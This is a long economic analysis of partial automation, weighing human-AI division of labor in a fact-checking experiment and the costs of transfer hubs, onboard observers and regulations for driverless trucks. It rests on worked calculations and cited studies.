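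Suppose a worker divides ten hours evenly among five steps and does each at 80 percent quality. The finished product is worth 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent of a perfect one. A machine then takes over one step at 70 percent quality. The worker now has two and a half hours for each remaining step instead of two, which we assume raises their quality to 85 percent. The product is now worth 37 percent of a perfect one, even though the machine does its step worse than the worker did. If the machine's quality were 40 percent, the product would be worth 21 percent and the employer would be better off without the machine.

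Gans and Goldfarb call this effect "focus." It means that automating one step changes the return on automating the others, so an employer may need to adopt several machines together or none, even if each machine has been improving gradually. Workers' pay can also rise under partial automation, because the steps they still do become more valuable. The worked case would then understate the saving, since it counts only the wages the employer stops paying. The result is theoretical, and how far it applies depends on whether the remaining steps improve when people have more time for them.

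### Sending whole cases to one or the other

In Li and colleagues' model, the AI narrows down each case and a person finishes it. The alternative is to let the AI decide some cases alone and give the others to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) compares these designs in an online experiment where participants judged whether factual statements were true.

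The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements it rated 70 percent likely to be true were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers used the results to measure how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, and from that worked out the best division of labor. In the second stage, they tested five designs on new participants, who judged 40 statements each. The table shows four of these designs and the AI on its own, with human time averaged over all statements, including those no person saw.

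| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but having them decide the cases where its estimate was uncertain still improved the result. In the best design, the AI decided cases with estimates below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining cases added 0.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

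Many employers would use such a tool by giving people every case along with the AI's estimate. This took nearly three times as much human time as dividing the cases between people and the AI, and it gave a worse result. Participants trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. They also put in less effort when the AI's estimate was close to certain, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50 percent likely to be true.

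An earlier study of radiologists, also led by Agarwal, reached a similar conclusion. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the best solution was to assign cases to people or to AI, but rarely to a person assisted by AI, unless someone could correct the radiologists' mistakes in using the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI, whereas the fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in themselves.

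Dividing cases this way requires a cutoff, and a cautious employer can always set it so that people decide every case. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that this meets any quality requirement but automates nothing. The paper's method uses a sample of expert evaluations to find how much an organization can automate while still meeting its quality standard. Paying for those evaluations adds to the fixed costs.

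### When accuracy becomes cheap

Li and colleagues model a firm that trains a fairly small system for one task. In a footnote, they say very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" at reasonable levels of difficulty, but they leave such models out because most industrial tasks are simple. However, a buyer in 2026 can rent a large general-purpose model without paying to develop it, which removes much of the steep rise in cost that made partial automation attractive.

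In the worked case, the best choice is sensitive to the cost of full accuracy. If full accuracy cost $8 million instead of $12 million, the total cost for the employer with a $20 million wage bill would fall to $12 million, less than the $14 million for the medium system.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how a better model would change their design by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Alone, the new model agreed with the database's answers on 86.4 percent of statements. The share of cases that should go to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people decided every case with the new model's estimate available to them, accuracy would be 83 percent, lower than the model's accuracy alone.

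These figures assume that people respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The researchers also checked 20 cases in which the new model disagreed with the database and found that 12 of the database's answers were wrong or ambiguous, so an advantage of 0.4 points is small compared with the flaws in the database.

The experiment was designed only to maximize accuracy, without counting the cost of human time. At $30 an hour and about 44 seconds per case sent to a person, human help cost about $7 for each extra correct answer with the older model and would cost about $13 with the newer one. The improvement in AI has therefore reduced the total cost of human help but raised the cost of preventing each error. A company that loses $10 per error should have used human help with the older model but should drop it with the newer one. A company that loses $500 per error should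 use human help with both.

### When a partial arrangement lasts

Partial automation is stable if automating the remaining human work would cost more than it saves, even after any change in prices or volume that the buyer can foresee. In the worked case with a $20 million wage bill, moving from the medium system to full accuracy costs an extra $6 million and saves $4 million in wages. Partial automation remains cheaper unless that extra cost falls by a third or the wage bill grows by half.

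Partial automation is more likely to be stable when the employer can combine the leftover work from many machines into full-time jobs and each unit changes hands only once or twice. It is also more likely to be stable when people have information the machine can't get, like the casino manager who overhears whispering, because a better model won't make their contribution obsolete. Expensive errors are another reason to keep people, if they actually catch them.

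Human fallback is only a temporary stage if each machine needs its own person, since it saves almost no labor until that person leaves. The buyer should count that person's wages as a development cost and ask the vendor what has to happen before the person is no longer needed. Fallback is also likely to be temporary when a vendor can spread the cost of improving accuracy over many customers, or when people contribute less with each new model. In that case, the buyer should repeat the calculation whenever the model changes and avoid long commitments to staff or contractors whose only job is fallback.

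Partial automation can last a long time even if it is only a stage. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data from automated work helps to automate more of it. Even when the economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law, so the decline slows over time. In the simplest such curve, the share halves each time the elapsed time doubles. If people did 40 percent of the tasks after five years, they would still do 20 percent after ten and 10 percent after twenty. A buyer who expects full automation eventually may therefore have to pay for human fallback throughout the life of the system.

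## Dividing a job by stage: transfer hubs in trucking

Most of a long truck trip is on highways. The rest is on city streets, in parking lots and at loading docks, which developers of driverless trucks long expected to be harder to automate. Many of them therefore planned to use transfer hubs and leave both ends of the trip to human drivers.

### A load's route through two hubs

1. A driver collects the trailer from the sender and takes it to a hub near the highway.
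2. Workers uncouple the trailer, couple it to a driverless truck and inspect the truck before it leaves.
3. The driverless truck takes the trailer to a hub near its destination.
4. Workers there move the trailer to another human-driven truck.
5. A second driver takes it through local traffic to the customer and backs it up to the loading dock.

McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* lists the costs that transfer hubs add to each trip regardless of its length: the detour to the hub, the trailer swaps, the inspection, and local driving that costs more than it would as part of one long trip. Part of the local cost comes from driving empty, since a driver who leaves a trailer at a hub may have nothing to bring back.

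A more reliable driverless truck needs fewer rescues, but people still have to drive the first and last legs of the trip. Between the hubs, the truck can run through the night and doesn't have to get a driver home. Human drivers must rest after 11 hours at the wheel, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026).

### The Georgia Tech and Ryder study

*Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2024) estimates what hubs would save on real freight. The researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech, used 6,842 loads that Ryder, a large US logistics company, had to move in four weeks of October 2019. The average load traveled 242 miles. Ryder paid for part of the work.

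They placed 100 hubs at truck stops close to where many loads began or ended. They then used an optimization program to choose which loads went through the hubs and to plan routes for up to 100 driverless trucks. Human drivers took every other load directly to its destination and returned with empty trucks.

The study measures cost in equivalent human-driven distance, so a cost of 100 km is whatever it costs to drive a human-operated truck 100 km. For a load that goes through two hubs,

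cost = (first leg + last leg) / (1 − β) + (1 − α) × (highway leg + empty drive to the next load)

β is the share of local driving that is empty. At β = 25%, moving a trailer 30 km takes 40 km of driving. α is the discount on driverless distance, mainly because nobody has to pay a driver. At α = 25%, 100 driverless km cost as much as 75 human-driven ones. Lee and colleagues consider this conservative, because an earlier study had predicted that driverless trucks would be 29 to 45 percent cheaper per mile.

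The table gives their results for 100 driverless trucks and α = 25%.

| | Loads | Distance (km) | Empty | Cost factor | Cost (equivalent km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Today:** human truck, out and back | 6,842 | 5,323,357 | 50% | 1 | 5,323,357 |
| **With hubs:** driverless highway legs | 4,828 | 2,598,418 | 29% | 0.75 | 1,948,814 |
| Human local legs for the same loads | | 875,215 | 25% | 1 | 875,215 |
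| Human truck, out and back | 2,014 | 1,159,133 | 50% | 1 | 1,159,133 |
| **Total with hubs** | 6,842 | 4,632,766 | | | 3,983,162 |
| **Saving** | | 690,591 (13.0%) | | | 1,340,195 (25.2%) |

In the first line, every truck drives out full and returns empty, so half of the distance is driven empty. With hubs, 71 percent of the loads travel partly by driverless truck. Those trucks go from one load to the next instead of returning home, so they drive only 29 percent of their distance empty.

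The local legs make up a quarter of the distance driven for the hub loads but 31 percent of the cost. The 2,014 loads that stay with a human driver tend to be shorter, about 180 miles each way compared with about 270 for those that use the hubs.

The two savings in the last line are similar in size. Total distance falls by 13.0 percent, so costs would fall by that much even if a driverless mile cost the same as a human-driven one. The 25 percent discount on driverless distance adds 12.2 points. At the study's rough price of $2 per mile, the combined saving is about $1.7 million over the four weeks.

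Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the network. Savings ranged from 20 percent with 50 driverless trucks at α = 25% to 37 percent with 250 trucks at α = 40%, and most of the benefit came from the first 100 trucks. With only 50 hubs, the network saved at least 19.7 percent. Savings fell to between 13 and 21 percent when each driverless truck was assigned to one state and could pick up loads only there. A small carrier with few loads to combine should therefore expect smaller savings than a national one.

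Slower handovers reduced the savings surprisingly little. The standard case allows 30 minutes to load or unload a driverless truck. When the researchers raised this to as much as two hours, the program sent fewer loads through the hubs, but the savings fell by less than the number of loads did. However, the formula counts only the truck's time, with no separate charge for the workers who handle swaps and inspections, the rent on the yard, or the rescue of a truck that breaks down. Lee and colleagues leave the hubs' support staff to future research.

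### Why the saving does not apply to ordinary freight

Ryder supplied only what the study calls "challenging orders," single deliveries after which the truck returned empty because Ryder had found no return load. These orders are an obvious place to look for savings, but they are not typical. *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that they made up 24 percent of Ryder's Southeast sample and 53 percent of its empty miles.

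The totals in the table show roughly how much this matters. The 4,828 hub loads cover about 2.08 million km in one direction. If human-driven trucks found enough return freight to drive empty for only 15 percent of their distance, carrying those loads directly would take 2.45 million km. The same loads take 2.82 million km through the hub network, 15 percent more. The two totals would be equal only if the human-driven trucks drove empty for about 26 percent of their distance.

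This test is somewhat biased against hubs. A planner would send fewer loads through them if direct trucking were that efficient, and a wider mix of freight might shorten the driverless trucks' empty drives. But a carrier that already fills its trucks in both directions can't assume a saving close to 25 percent.

The 2021 study found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. For 437 orders in one week, with 17 hubs and a 25 percent discount on driverless miles (α = 25%), costs fell by 27 percent. They would have fallen by 10 percent with no discount. The driverless trucks ran 33 percent empty.

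Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck also scheduled the local drivers at some of the hubs and often found too little work to fill their week. Neither study includes the cost of this idle time. A driver who is paid for 40 hours but has only 25 hours of work costs 60 percent more per hour worked. The researchers suggest outsourcing the local legs or combining them with other deliveries in the area, which is easier in a large city than at a remote highway exit.

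### How long a haul has to be

A carrier with more ordinary freight can use the same formula to find when hubs pay. Suppose the two local legs total 40 miles with a trailer and the driverless leg is 30 miles shorter than the direct trip, so the route through the hubs is 10 miles longer overall. As in the study's main case, β and α are each 25 percent, and 29 percent of the driverless miles are empty. The human-driven truck that would otherwise make the whole trip runs 15 percent of its miles empty, an assumption each carrier should replace with its own figure.

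For a 240-mile trip, the local legs cost 40 / 0.75, or 53 equivalent miles. The driverless leg is 210 miles but requires 296 miles of driving, including empty miles, and costs 222 equivalent miles after the discount. The total is 275, compared with 240 / 0.85, or 282, for the human-driven truck.

The last column converts this to dollars using the American Transportation Research Institute's average cost of $2.26 per human-driven mile, as quoted by Axios.

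| Trip length | Local legs | Driverless leg | Total with hubs | Human-driven truck | Effect of using hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 53 | 74 | 127 | 118 | costs about $20 more |
| 240 miles | 53 | 222 | 275 | 282 | saves about $15 |
| 600 miles | 53 | 602 | 655 | 706 | saves about $115 |

Hubs break even on trips of about 180 miles. Driverless miles are 25 percent cheaper, but hubs save at most 10 percent even on very long trips, because in this example the driverless truck runs empty almost twice as often as the human-driven one.

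With savings this thin, small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even trip length | Saving on a 600-mile trip, in equivalent miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 miles | 50 |
| Driverless discount (α) of 40% | 84 miles | 171 |
| Driverless truck 15% empty | 91 miles | 150 |
| Driverless truck 33% empty | 346 miles | 14 |
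| Human-driven truck 10% empty | 395 miles | 11 |
| Human-driven truck 20% empty | 112 miles | 95 |
| Human-driven truck 50% empty | hubs always cheaper | 545 |
| Half of local miles empty (β = 50%) | 402 miles | 24 |
| 85 local miles instead of 40 | 680 miles | −10 |
| $100 per load for swaps, inspection and yards | 549 miles | 6 |

A carrier whose trucks always return empty should benefit from hubs at almost any distance, which explains the large savings on Ryder's loads. For a carrier that runs 10 percent empty, hubs barely save money at 600 miles.

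The figure of about 85 local miles per load comes from dividing the study's local distance, excluding empty miles, by the number of hub loads. The example's 40 miles would therefore require hubs to be much closer to customers than they would be with 100 hubs for the whole country. More hubs would shorten the local legs, as Lee and colleagues found when they tried 200, but each hub needs land, staff and enough traffic to stay busy.

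The $100 handover cost is an assumed figure, but it is not high for two swaps, an inspection and the use of two yards. It would cancel nearly all of the saving on a 600-mile trip.

If the discount on driverless miles is below about 16 percent, hubs don't save money at any distance in this example. Axios quotes a Goldman estimate of $8.60 per mile for a driverless truck today, which would mean no discount. The study and the example therefore both assume a future in which driverless trucks are much cheaper.

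### What Uber Freight and McKinsey found

Uber Freight's *Our new report examines the future of autonomous trucking*, apparently from 2022, is more optimistic. The company, which matches freight with trucks, used past carrier prices to estimate that hubs would work for everyone involved on 80 percent of lanes, or regular routes, if the middle of the trip cost $1 per mile, and on 40 percent if it cost $2. These prices cover the driverless trucks and the hubs but not the local legs.

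At today's average of $2.26 per human-driven mile, a price of $2 is a discount of only 12 percent, too small to make hubs worthwhile in the example above. The results can differ because prices vary by lane, and where human-driven trucks are expensive, a larger discount is available to cover local legs. They may also differ because Uber Freight looked at what carriers charged, which can be well above or below their costs.

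Uber Freight had reasons to favor hubs, since it had partnered with the driverless truck developers Waymo and Aurora and was offering its own network of carriers for the human-driven legs. The gap between 80 and 40 percent is still informative, because it shows how much of the case for hubs depends on a price that nobody had yet achieved.

McKinsey, using data up to 2023, is more cautious about short trips. It considers hubs unlikely to be profitable below 100 miles, and expects trips of 200 to 400 miles to become profitable only as the technology gets cheaper and trucks need less remote help. The example above is consistent with the 100-mile figure. At 240 miles, it shows a saving of $15, which a single extra hub fee could cancel.

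For trips of more than 1,500 miles, McKinsey estimates that driverless trucks could lower the total cost per mile by 42 percent. In the example, driverless miles would need a discount of more than 50 percent to produce the same saving. The results differ partly because McKinsey includes the extra pay drivers earn for nights away from home, while the example charges the same for every human-driven mile. McKinsey's estimate also depends on large future declines in the cost of vehicles, maintenance and remote operations.

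### Driving to the customer's yard

Many developers now want to avoid hubs. In early 2026, Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment* reported that most of the leading companies planned to drive the whole route between customers' sites, including local streets. Robert Brown of Bot Auto, a startup that hauls freight with its own driverless trucks, said paying for short hauls at both ends "eats that margin really quick." Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, objected to trailer swaps and said customers wanted deliveries to their own sites.

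In FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway*, Lior Ron said that the human-driven legs add "$200 to $300 on both sides" and that customers would not pay a cent of it. If he meant the total for both ends, his estimate fits the Georgia Tech study, whose local legs would cost about $256 per load at $2.26 per mile. That range would raise the break-even trip length in the example from 180 miles to between about 470 and 840 miles. If he meant $200 to $300 at each end, the break-even length would be at least 1,200 miles.

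Ron is the chief operating officer of Waabi, which sells door-to-door driving, so he has an interest in making hubs look expensive. He also founded Uber Freight and ran it when it was arguing for hubs. Uber Freight has since invested in Waabi, according to FreightWaves' *Waabi appoints Lior Ron as COO amid commercial push*. His arguments have changed along with the product, but the lower reading of his estimate is plausible because it agrees with the study's mileage.

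He also pointed out that the mileage formula leaves out the fines some retailers charge carriers that arrive outside a delivery window. A load that passes through two hubs travels in three legs, and each can run late. If each leg is on time 98 percent of the time and delays are independent, the whole delivery is on time only about 94 percent of the time. A planner can add slack at the hubs, but then the trailers and drivers spend more time waiting.

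The companies' operations are still some way behind these plans. Aurora (2026) announced in February that its software could support routes to customers' sites and map new ones automatically. The company had started such deliveries by then, but with supervision, according to AllMind's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. However, Aurora told shareholders in May that its trucks already drive 7 miles of local streets to and from the highway in Houston.

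In April 2026, Bot Auto's first commercial load with nobody aboard went 230 miles between two truck parking sites, one in Houston and one just south of Dallas (Industrial Distribution's *Bot Auto Delivers First Fully Humanless Commercial Truckload*). Founder Xiaodi Hou told Robotics & Automation News (2026) that the company was "making money on every mile." But freight rarely begins or ends at a truck parking site. If another carrier moved the trailer at either end, a shipper comparing this service with an ordinary truck has to include the cost of those miles.

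Waabi says it has had all the features it needs for local streets since early 2025. Waabi (2025) argues that more than 40 percent of the miles that tractor-trailers drive are on surface streets, which include major roads as well as small ones. In October 2026, Waabi and Volvo began hauling freight for a customer between Dallas and Houston (WBAP, *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston*, 2026). Trucking Dive reported that Volvo did not plan to remove the safety drivers until early 2027.

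FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October, however, that the founder of Kodiak, another developer, was putting highway applications first. Ron himself expects 5 to 15 percent of the future driverless network to run between hubs. Fleets are also still small. In July, Aurora expected to have only 20 to 25 trucks in service in the third quarter. The move away from hubs is so far a decision about what to build, and no public accounts from a large driverless fleet show that it is profitable.

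### What skipping the hubs is worth

The example gives an estimate of what a developer gains by having its trucks drive to the customer. If the driverless truck makes the whole trip, with the same discount and empty share as before, the cost changes as follows.

| Trip length | Human-driven truck | Driverless with hubs | Driverless door to door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 118 | 127 | 106 |
| 240 miles | 282 | 275 | 254 |
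| 600 miles | 706 | 655 | 634 |

Skipping the hubs saves about 22 equivalent miles per load, or $49, at every trip length. With the study's longer local legs, it saves about $185. Both figures leave out the cost of swaps, inspections and yards, so the actual saving is larger.

This matters most for short trips, where hubs turn a possible saving into a loss. Aurora planned to haul sand for oil and gas wells over a 60-mile route for more than 20 hours a day, MarketBeat reported. The route is well short of the 100 miles that McKinsey considers the minimum for hubs. Driverless trucks could still make sense there without hubs, especially because a sand truck presumably returns empty with or without a driver, so automation would not add empty miles.

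Automating local driving is worthwhile only if the extra trouble it causes costs less than the saving. Local streets have more pedestrians, awkward turns and tight entrances, so a truck may need help more often (a higher p), and blocking a customer's gate may be expensive (a higher F). In the hub model, the local driver also deals with the customer. Without that driver, someone at the site may have to direct the truck and handle the paperwork, and the trucking company's accounts will not show that person's time.

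Suppose an automated truck saves $185 per load by driving door to door instead of using transfer hubs, and each rescue on local streets costs $400, including the delay. Skipping the hubs then saves money as long as fewer than 46 percent of loads need a rescue. If the hubs are so close to the customers that skipping them saves only $49, the limit falls to 12 percent. A carrier can therefore start door-to-door service with customers who are far from any hub but have yards that are easy to enter, and keep human drivers for the difficult ones.

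## Keeping a person in the cab: driverless trucks with observers

In the examples above, a driverless truck that skips the hubs saves $49 to $185 per load. An observer paid like a driver costs about $617 on a 600-mile trip, so a carrier's first concern should be whether anyone has to ride along.

### Paying for both the person and the equipment

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), which surveys US carriers every year, puts the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at $2.336 per mile, the highest it has recorded (ATRI 2026). The $2.26 that Axios quotes was the 2024 figure. Driver wages made up 81.8 cents of the 2025 cost and benefits another 21 cents, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026), so the driver accounted for 44 percent of the total.

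Goldman Sachs estimates that self-driving technology adds $125,000 to $150,000 to the price of a truck. Axios puts that price at about $200,000 without the trailer. The table spreads the midpoint of Goldman's range over five years at the average of about 86,000 miles a year, and assumes that an observer earns as much as a driver.

| Cost per mile | Human-driven | Automated, with observer | Automated, nobody aboard |
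|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or observer | $1.028 | $1.028 | none |
| Fuel | $0.482 | $0.482 | $0.482 |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | $0.404 | $0.404 |
| Repairs, insurance, tires, tolls and permits | $0.422 | $0.422 | $0.422 |
| Self-driving equipment | none | $0.320 | $0.320 |
| **Total** | **$2.336** | **$2.656** | **$1.628** |

With an observer aboard, the carrier pays 32 cents per mile more than it did before. The break-even fallback rate is below zero, so the truck loses money even if it never needs help. To make up the 32 cents, automation would have to cut combined fuel and insurance costs by more than half, or the observer would have to accept 31 percent less pay than a driver. Few carriers could absorb the loss, since ATRI reports that operating margins in ordinary truckload freight were below 1 percent in 2025, or roughly 2 cents per mile.

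The last column excludes remote staff, roadside crews and the developer's own expenses. Together, these could add about 71 cents per mile before the driverless truck costs as much as the human-driven one.

### Goldman's forecast

Goldman expects driverless trucks to become cheaper than human-driven ones around 2028. SupplyChainBrain's *Autonomous Trucks Could Beat Human-Driven Ones on Costs by 2028* reports that Goldman expects the cost of a driverless truck to fall from $8.56 per mile in 2025 to $2.03 by 2035, while the cost of a human-driven truck rises from $2.55 to $2.84 as wages increase. Goldman's 2025 figure for human-driven trucks is higher than ATRI's, which makes driverless trucks look slightly better by comparison.

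Adding an observer at today's pay to Goldman's 2035 figure gives $3.06, so even then the automated truck would still cost more than the human-driven one.

The 2028 date is ambitious. If the cost of a human-driven truck rises steadily, it will be about $2.64 per mile that year, so the driverless truck's cost has to make nine tenths of its ten-year fall in the first three years. Cheaper equipment can't account for much of that. Goldman expects the equipment to cost $35,000 to $40,000 by 2035, which would save only about 23 cents per mile on the assumptions in the table. Most of the fall presumably has to come from spreading staff and overhead over many more miles, which depends on how fast fleets grow.

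### One load from Houston to Dallas

Bot Auto says it is already profitable on one route. Its first commercial load with nobody aboard cost $1.89 per mile and brought in the equivalent of $2.70 per mile, Axios reported. The 230-mile trip therefore cost about $435 and brought in about $621.

The trip shows that the truck could do the run unaided on that day. It provides almost no information about the fallback rate, since a truck that needed rescuing on half its trips would still have an even chance of finishing the first one without help. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one trip in 100 needs a rescue, Bot Auto would have to complete about 300 trips in a row without one.

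The cost also depends on what the company counts. If someone in an office had watched the truck for four hours at $30 an hour, that would have added 52 cents per mile, more than the 37-cent advantage over the $2.26 Axios used for comparison. SupplyChainBrain reports that the trip involved no remote human feedback and that Bot Auto's founder called the cost "all-in." But a person can watch without giving feedback, and an all-in cost depends on how many trips share the overhead.

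The comparison is also generous. ATRI's 2025 average for the South-Central region, which includes Texas, was $2.23, the lowest in the country. Trucks also have to make the return trip, and at these prices Bot Auto would need paying freight on at least 70 percent of its miles to break even.

### Aurora, Paccar and the person who came back

Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in May 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, the parent company of the truck makers Peterbilt and Kenworth, asked for an observer in the cab. Paccar was concerned about prototype parts, according to Trucking Dive. Better driving software could not resolve that concern, so Aurora could have cut its fallback rate to zero and still had an observer in the cab.

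Aurora removed the observer when it switched to tractors from another manufacturer, International. It hired Roush Industries to fit its equipment to them. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reported the launch on July 22, about 14 months after Paccar's request. The new equipment costs half as much to build as the old.

Paccar has not changed its position. Chief executive Preston Feight said on July 28 that the company did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Paccar and Aurora still plan to install Aurora's third-generation equipment in trucks on Paccar's assembly lines. A carrier that orders one of those trucks should ask who decides when the driver can leave, and put the answer in the contract. Paccar has little financial reason to hurry,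 because its name is on the truck if a part fails and somebody else pays the observer.

Observers' wages hardly mattered at Aurora's scale. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the company's total at 440,000 miles by June. Observers for all those miles would have cost about $450,000 at a driver's average pay. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, on revenue of $2 million.

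The observers' wages become a problem as the fleet grows. In July Aurora was operating 25 trucks, and it planned to have more than 200 by the end of the year, which would bring in about $80 million annually. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora aims to charge more than $2 per mile when it runs the truck itself. At $2, each truck would have to drive about 200,000 miles a year to produce that revenue. Observers on all those miles would cost about $41 million, or about half the revenue.

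Aurora wants customers to own the trucks from 2027 and pay a subscription of more than 85 cents per mile. A carrier that pays exactly 85 cents and no longer needs a driver saves about 18 cents per mile, if the subscription covers the equipment. If the carrier has to keep the driver, it is 85 cents per mile worse off.

Aurora's break-even point is much further away. Chief executive Chris Urmson told analysts that cheaper hardware supports a "breakeven gross margin target," Trucking Dive reported. At that target, revenue would cover the direct cost of the service but not research and development, which cost $211 million in the second quarter. At 85 cents a mile and 200,000 miles a year, a truck brings in $170,000 a year, so Aurora would need almost 5,000 trucks to match that rate of spending. Hirschbach, a carrier, has signed a preliminary agreement for 500. In October FleetOwner reported that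 Aurora expected revenue in 2027 to be 150 percent above its level in late 2026. If that level is the $80 million annual rate, the forecast is about $200 million, which is less than one quarter's loss.

Kodiak, another developer, planned to remove its observer by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). By late October, it had an agreement for 75 trucks.

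### What the observer added to safety

Aurora added an observer in 2025 and removed the observer in 2026, but the truck and the self-driving equipment changed at the same time as the removal, so a difference in crashes could come from any of the three changes.

The trucks have also driven too few miles for a difference to be detectable. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports no collisions attributed to its system in more than 100,000 driverless miles, including miles with an observer aboard. Rallies' *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* reports the same for 250,000 miles. At the 95 percent confidence level, that record is still consistent with a rate as high as one collision every 83,000 miles, or about one per year for an average truck.

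Observer interventions are a more useful measure than crashes because they accumulate faster. Kodiak says its trucks complete the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control. If that holds over several hundred runs, the observer contributes very little to the driving. It is also unclear how much an observer could help, since watching an uneventful highway for hours resembles the tasks in the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, in which attention failed within about half an hour. An observer might still notice smoke or an odd noise, which is more relevant to Paccar's concern about parts.

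Even without good crash data, a carrier can work out how much harm an observer would have to prevent to justify the cost. ATRI's average premium for liability and cargo insurance is 10.6 cents per mile, about a tenth of what the observer costs. If a driverless truck were twice as dangerous as an ordinary one and an observer prevented all the extra crashes, the savings on premiums would still cover only that tenth.

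But premiums understate the worst cases. Fong mentions that C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, recently lost a $604 million suit. That sum would pay for observers on 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, for almost 15 years. A developer with one fatal crash might also lose its permits or its customers. I think these risks are the best argument for an observer in the first months on a new route or a new truck, when nobody knows the failure rate and the fleet is small enough for the wages to be trivial, though the argument weakens as the miles accumulate.

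### What the 11-hour limit costs

Keeping a person aboard also means lost time, because a truck with one person in the driver's seat normally has to stop when that person reaches the 11-hour driving limit.

The effect is largest on long routes. Aurora's lane between Fort Worth and Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, which takes 17 hours at an average of 60 miles per hour. A driver working alone has to take ten hours off during the trip, so the load arrives after about 27 hours. On a 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston, the limit doesn't delay any individual load, but a truck with nobody aboard can go out again at night.

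More hours also spread the price of the truck over more miles. The next table assumes that the truck and its self-driving equipment last five years, regardless of mileage.

| Miles per year | Truck, per mile | Equipment, per mile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86,000 | $0.28 | $0.32 | $0.60 |
| 200,000 | $0.12 | $0.14 | $0.26 |

The longer hours save 34 cents per mile, compared with $1.03 from dropping the observer's pay. The 34 cents is probably too high, since a truck that covers a million miles in five years will wear out sooner or sell for less. The saving on the equipment alone is 18 cents. Aurora says its new equipment will last a million miles, which would take almost 12 years at the average mileage. But the company already plans to start making the next generation in the second half of 2027, so the equipment has to work long hours to recover its cost before it is outdated.

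A carrier can recover this second benefit without removing observers by swapping them along the route. At the carrier Werner, Aurora trucks averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, according to AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*, apparently while observers were still aboard. That is more than 200,000 miles a year. A carrier that swaps observers still pays for every hour of observation and has to get them home.

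Removing the person does not guarantee the extra miles either. An average truck covers about 1,650 miles a week, or 30 hours of driving at 55 miles per hour, which is well within what the rules allow. Trucks also stand idle when a dock is closed or there is no load, and driverless trucks will too. ATRI found that carriers left 10 percent of their trucks without drivers in 2025, so many carriers were hardly short of truck hours.

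### The small jobs that remain

Setting out warning devices is one of a truck driver's smallest jobs, but it became a serious obstacle to driverless trucks because a truck with nobody aboard can't do it. When a truck stops on a highway, federal rules require somebody to set out the devices within ten minutes, as Truck Driver News explains. Federal Register (2024) lists the choices as three reflective triangles, six fusees (a type of flare), or three liquid-burning flares.

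Sending somebody to a truck would be very expensive. To reach any point on the route within ten minutes at 60 miles per hour, a company would need a crew every 20 miles, or 50 crews between Fort Worth and Phoenix.

In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of roadside warning devices. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, refused in December 2024 because they had not supplied enough data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. FMCSA (2026) then gave Aurora a temporary waiver from April 10 to July 9, 2026. Aurora also applied for a five-year exemption that other carriers could use after notifying the agency. PolicyRisk's *Trucks Get Green Light for Flashing Amber Brake Lights* reports that FMCSA granted it. The roadside warning rule never explicitly required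 a driver, but for a company without beacons it affected labor costs in much the same way as laws that require a person aboard.

Fueling and inspection are cheaper to handle because workers can do them at a terminal. If a worker earning $30 an hour spends half an hour on each truck before a 600-mile trip, the job costs $15, or 2.5 cents per mile. Sending an observer along to do the same work would cost 40 times as much.

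A truck can break down anywhere on its route. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull over somewhere safe and continue when they can, and the company sends a member of its team if a tire blows out. Suppose a call-out costs $500, including the delay. A carrier that saves 18 cents per mile on the subscription saves about $107 on a 600-mile trip, so if it has to pay for call-outs itself, it breaks even when 21 percent of trips need one. Blowouts are much less common than that, but a new system may stop for many other reasons.

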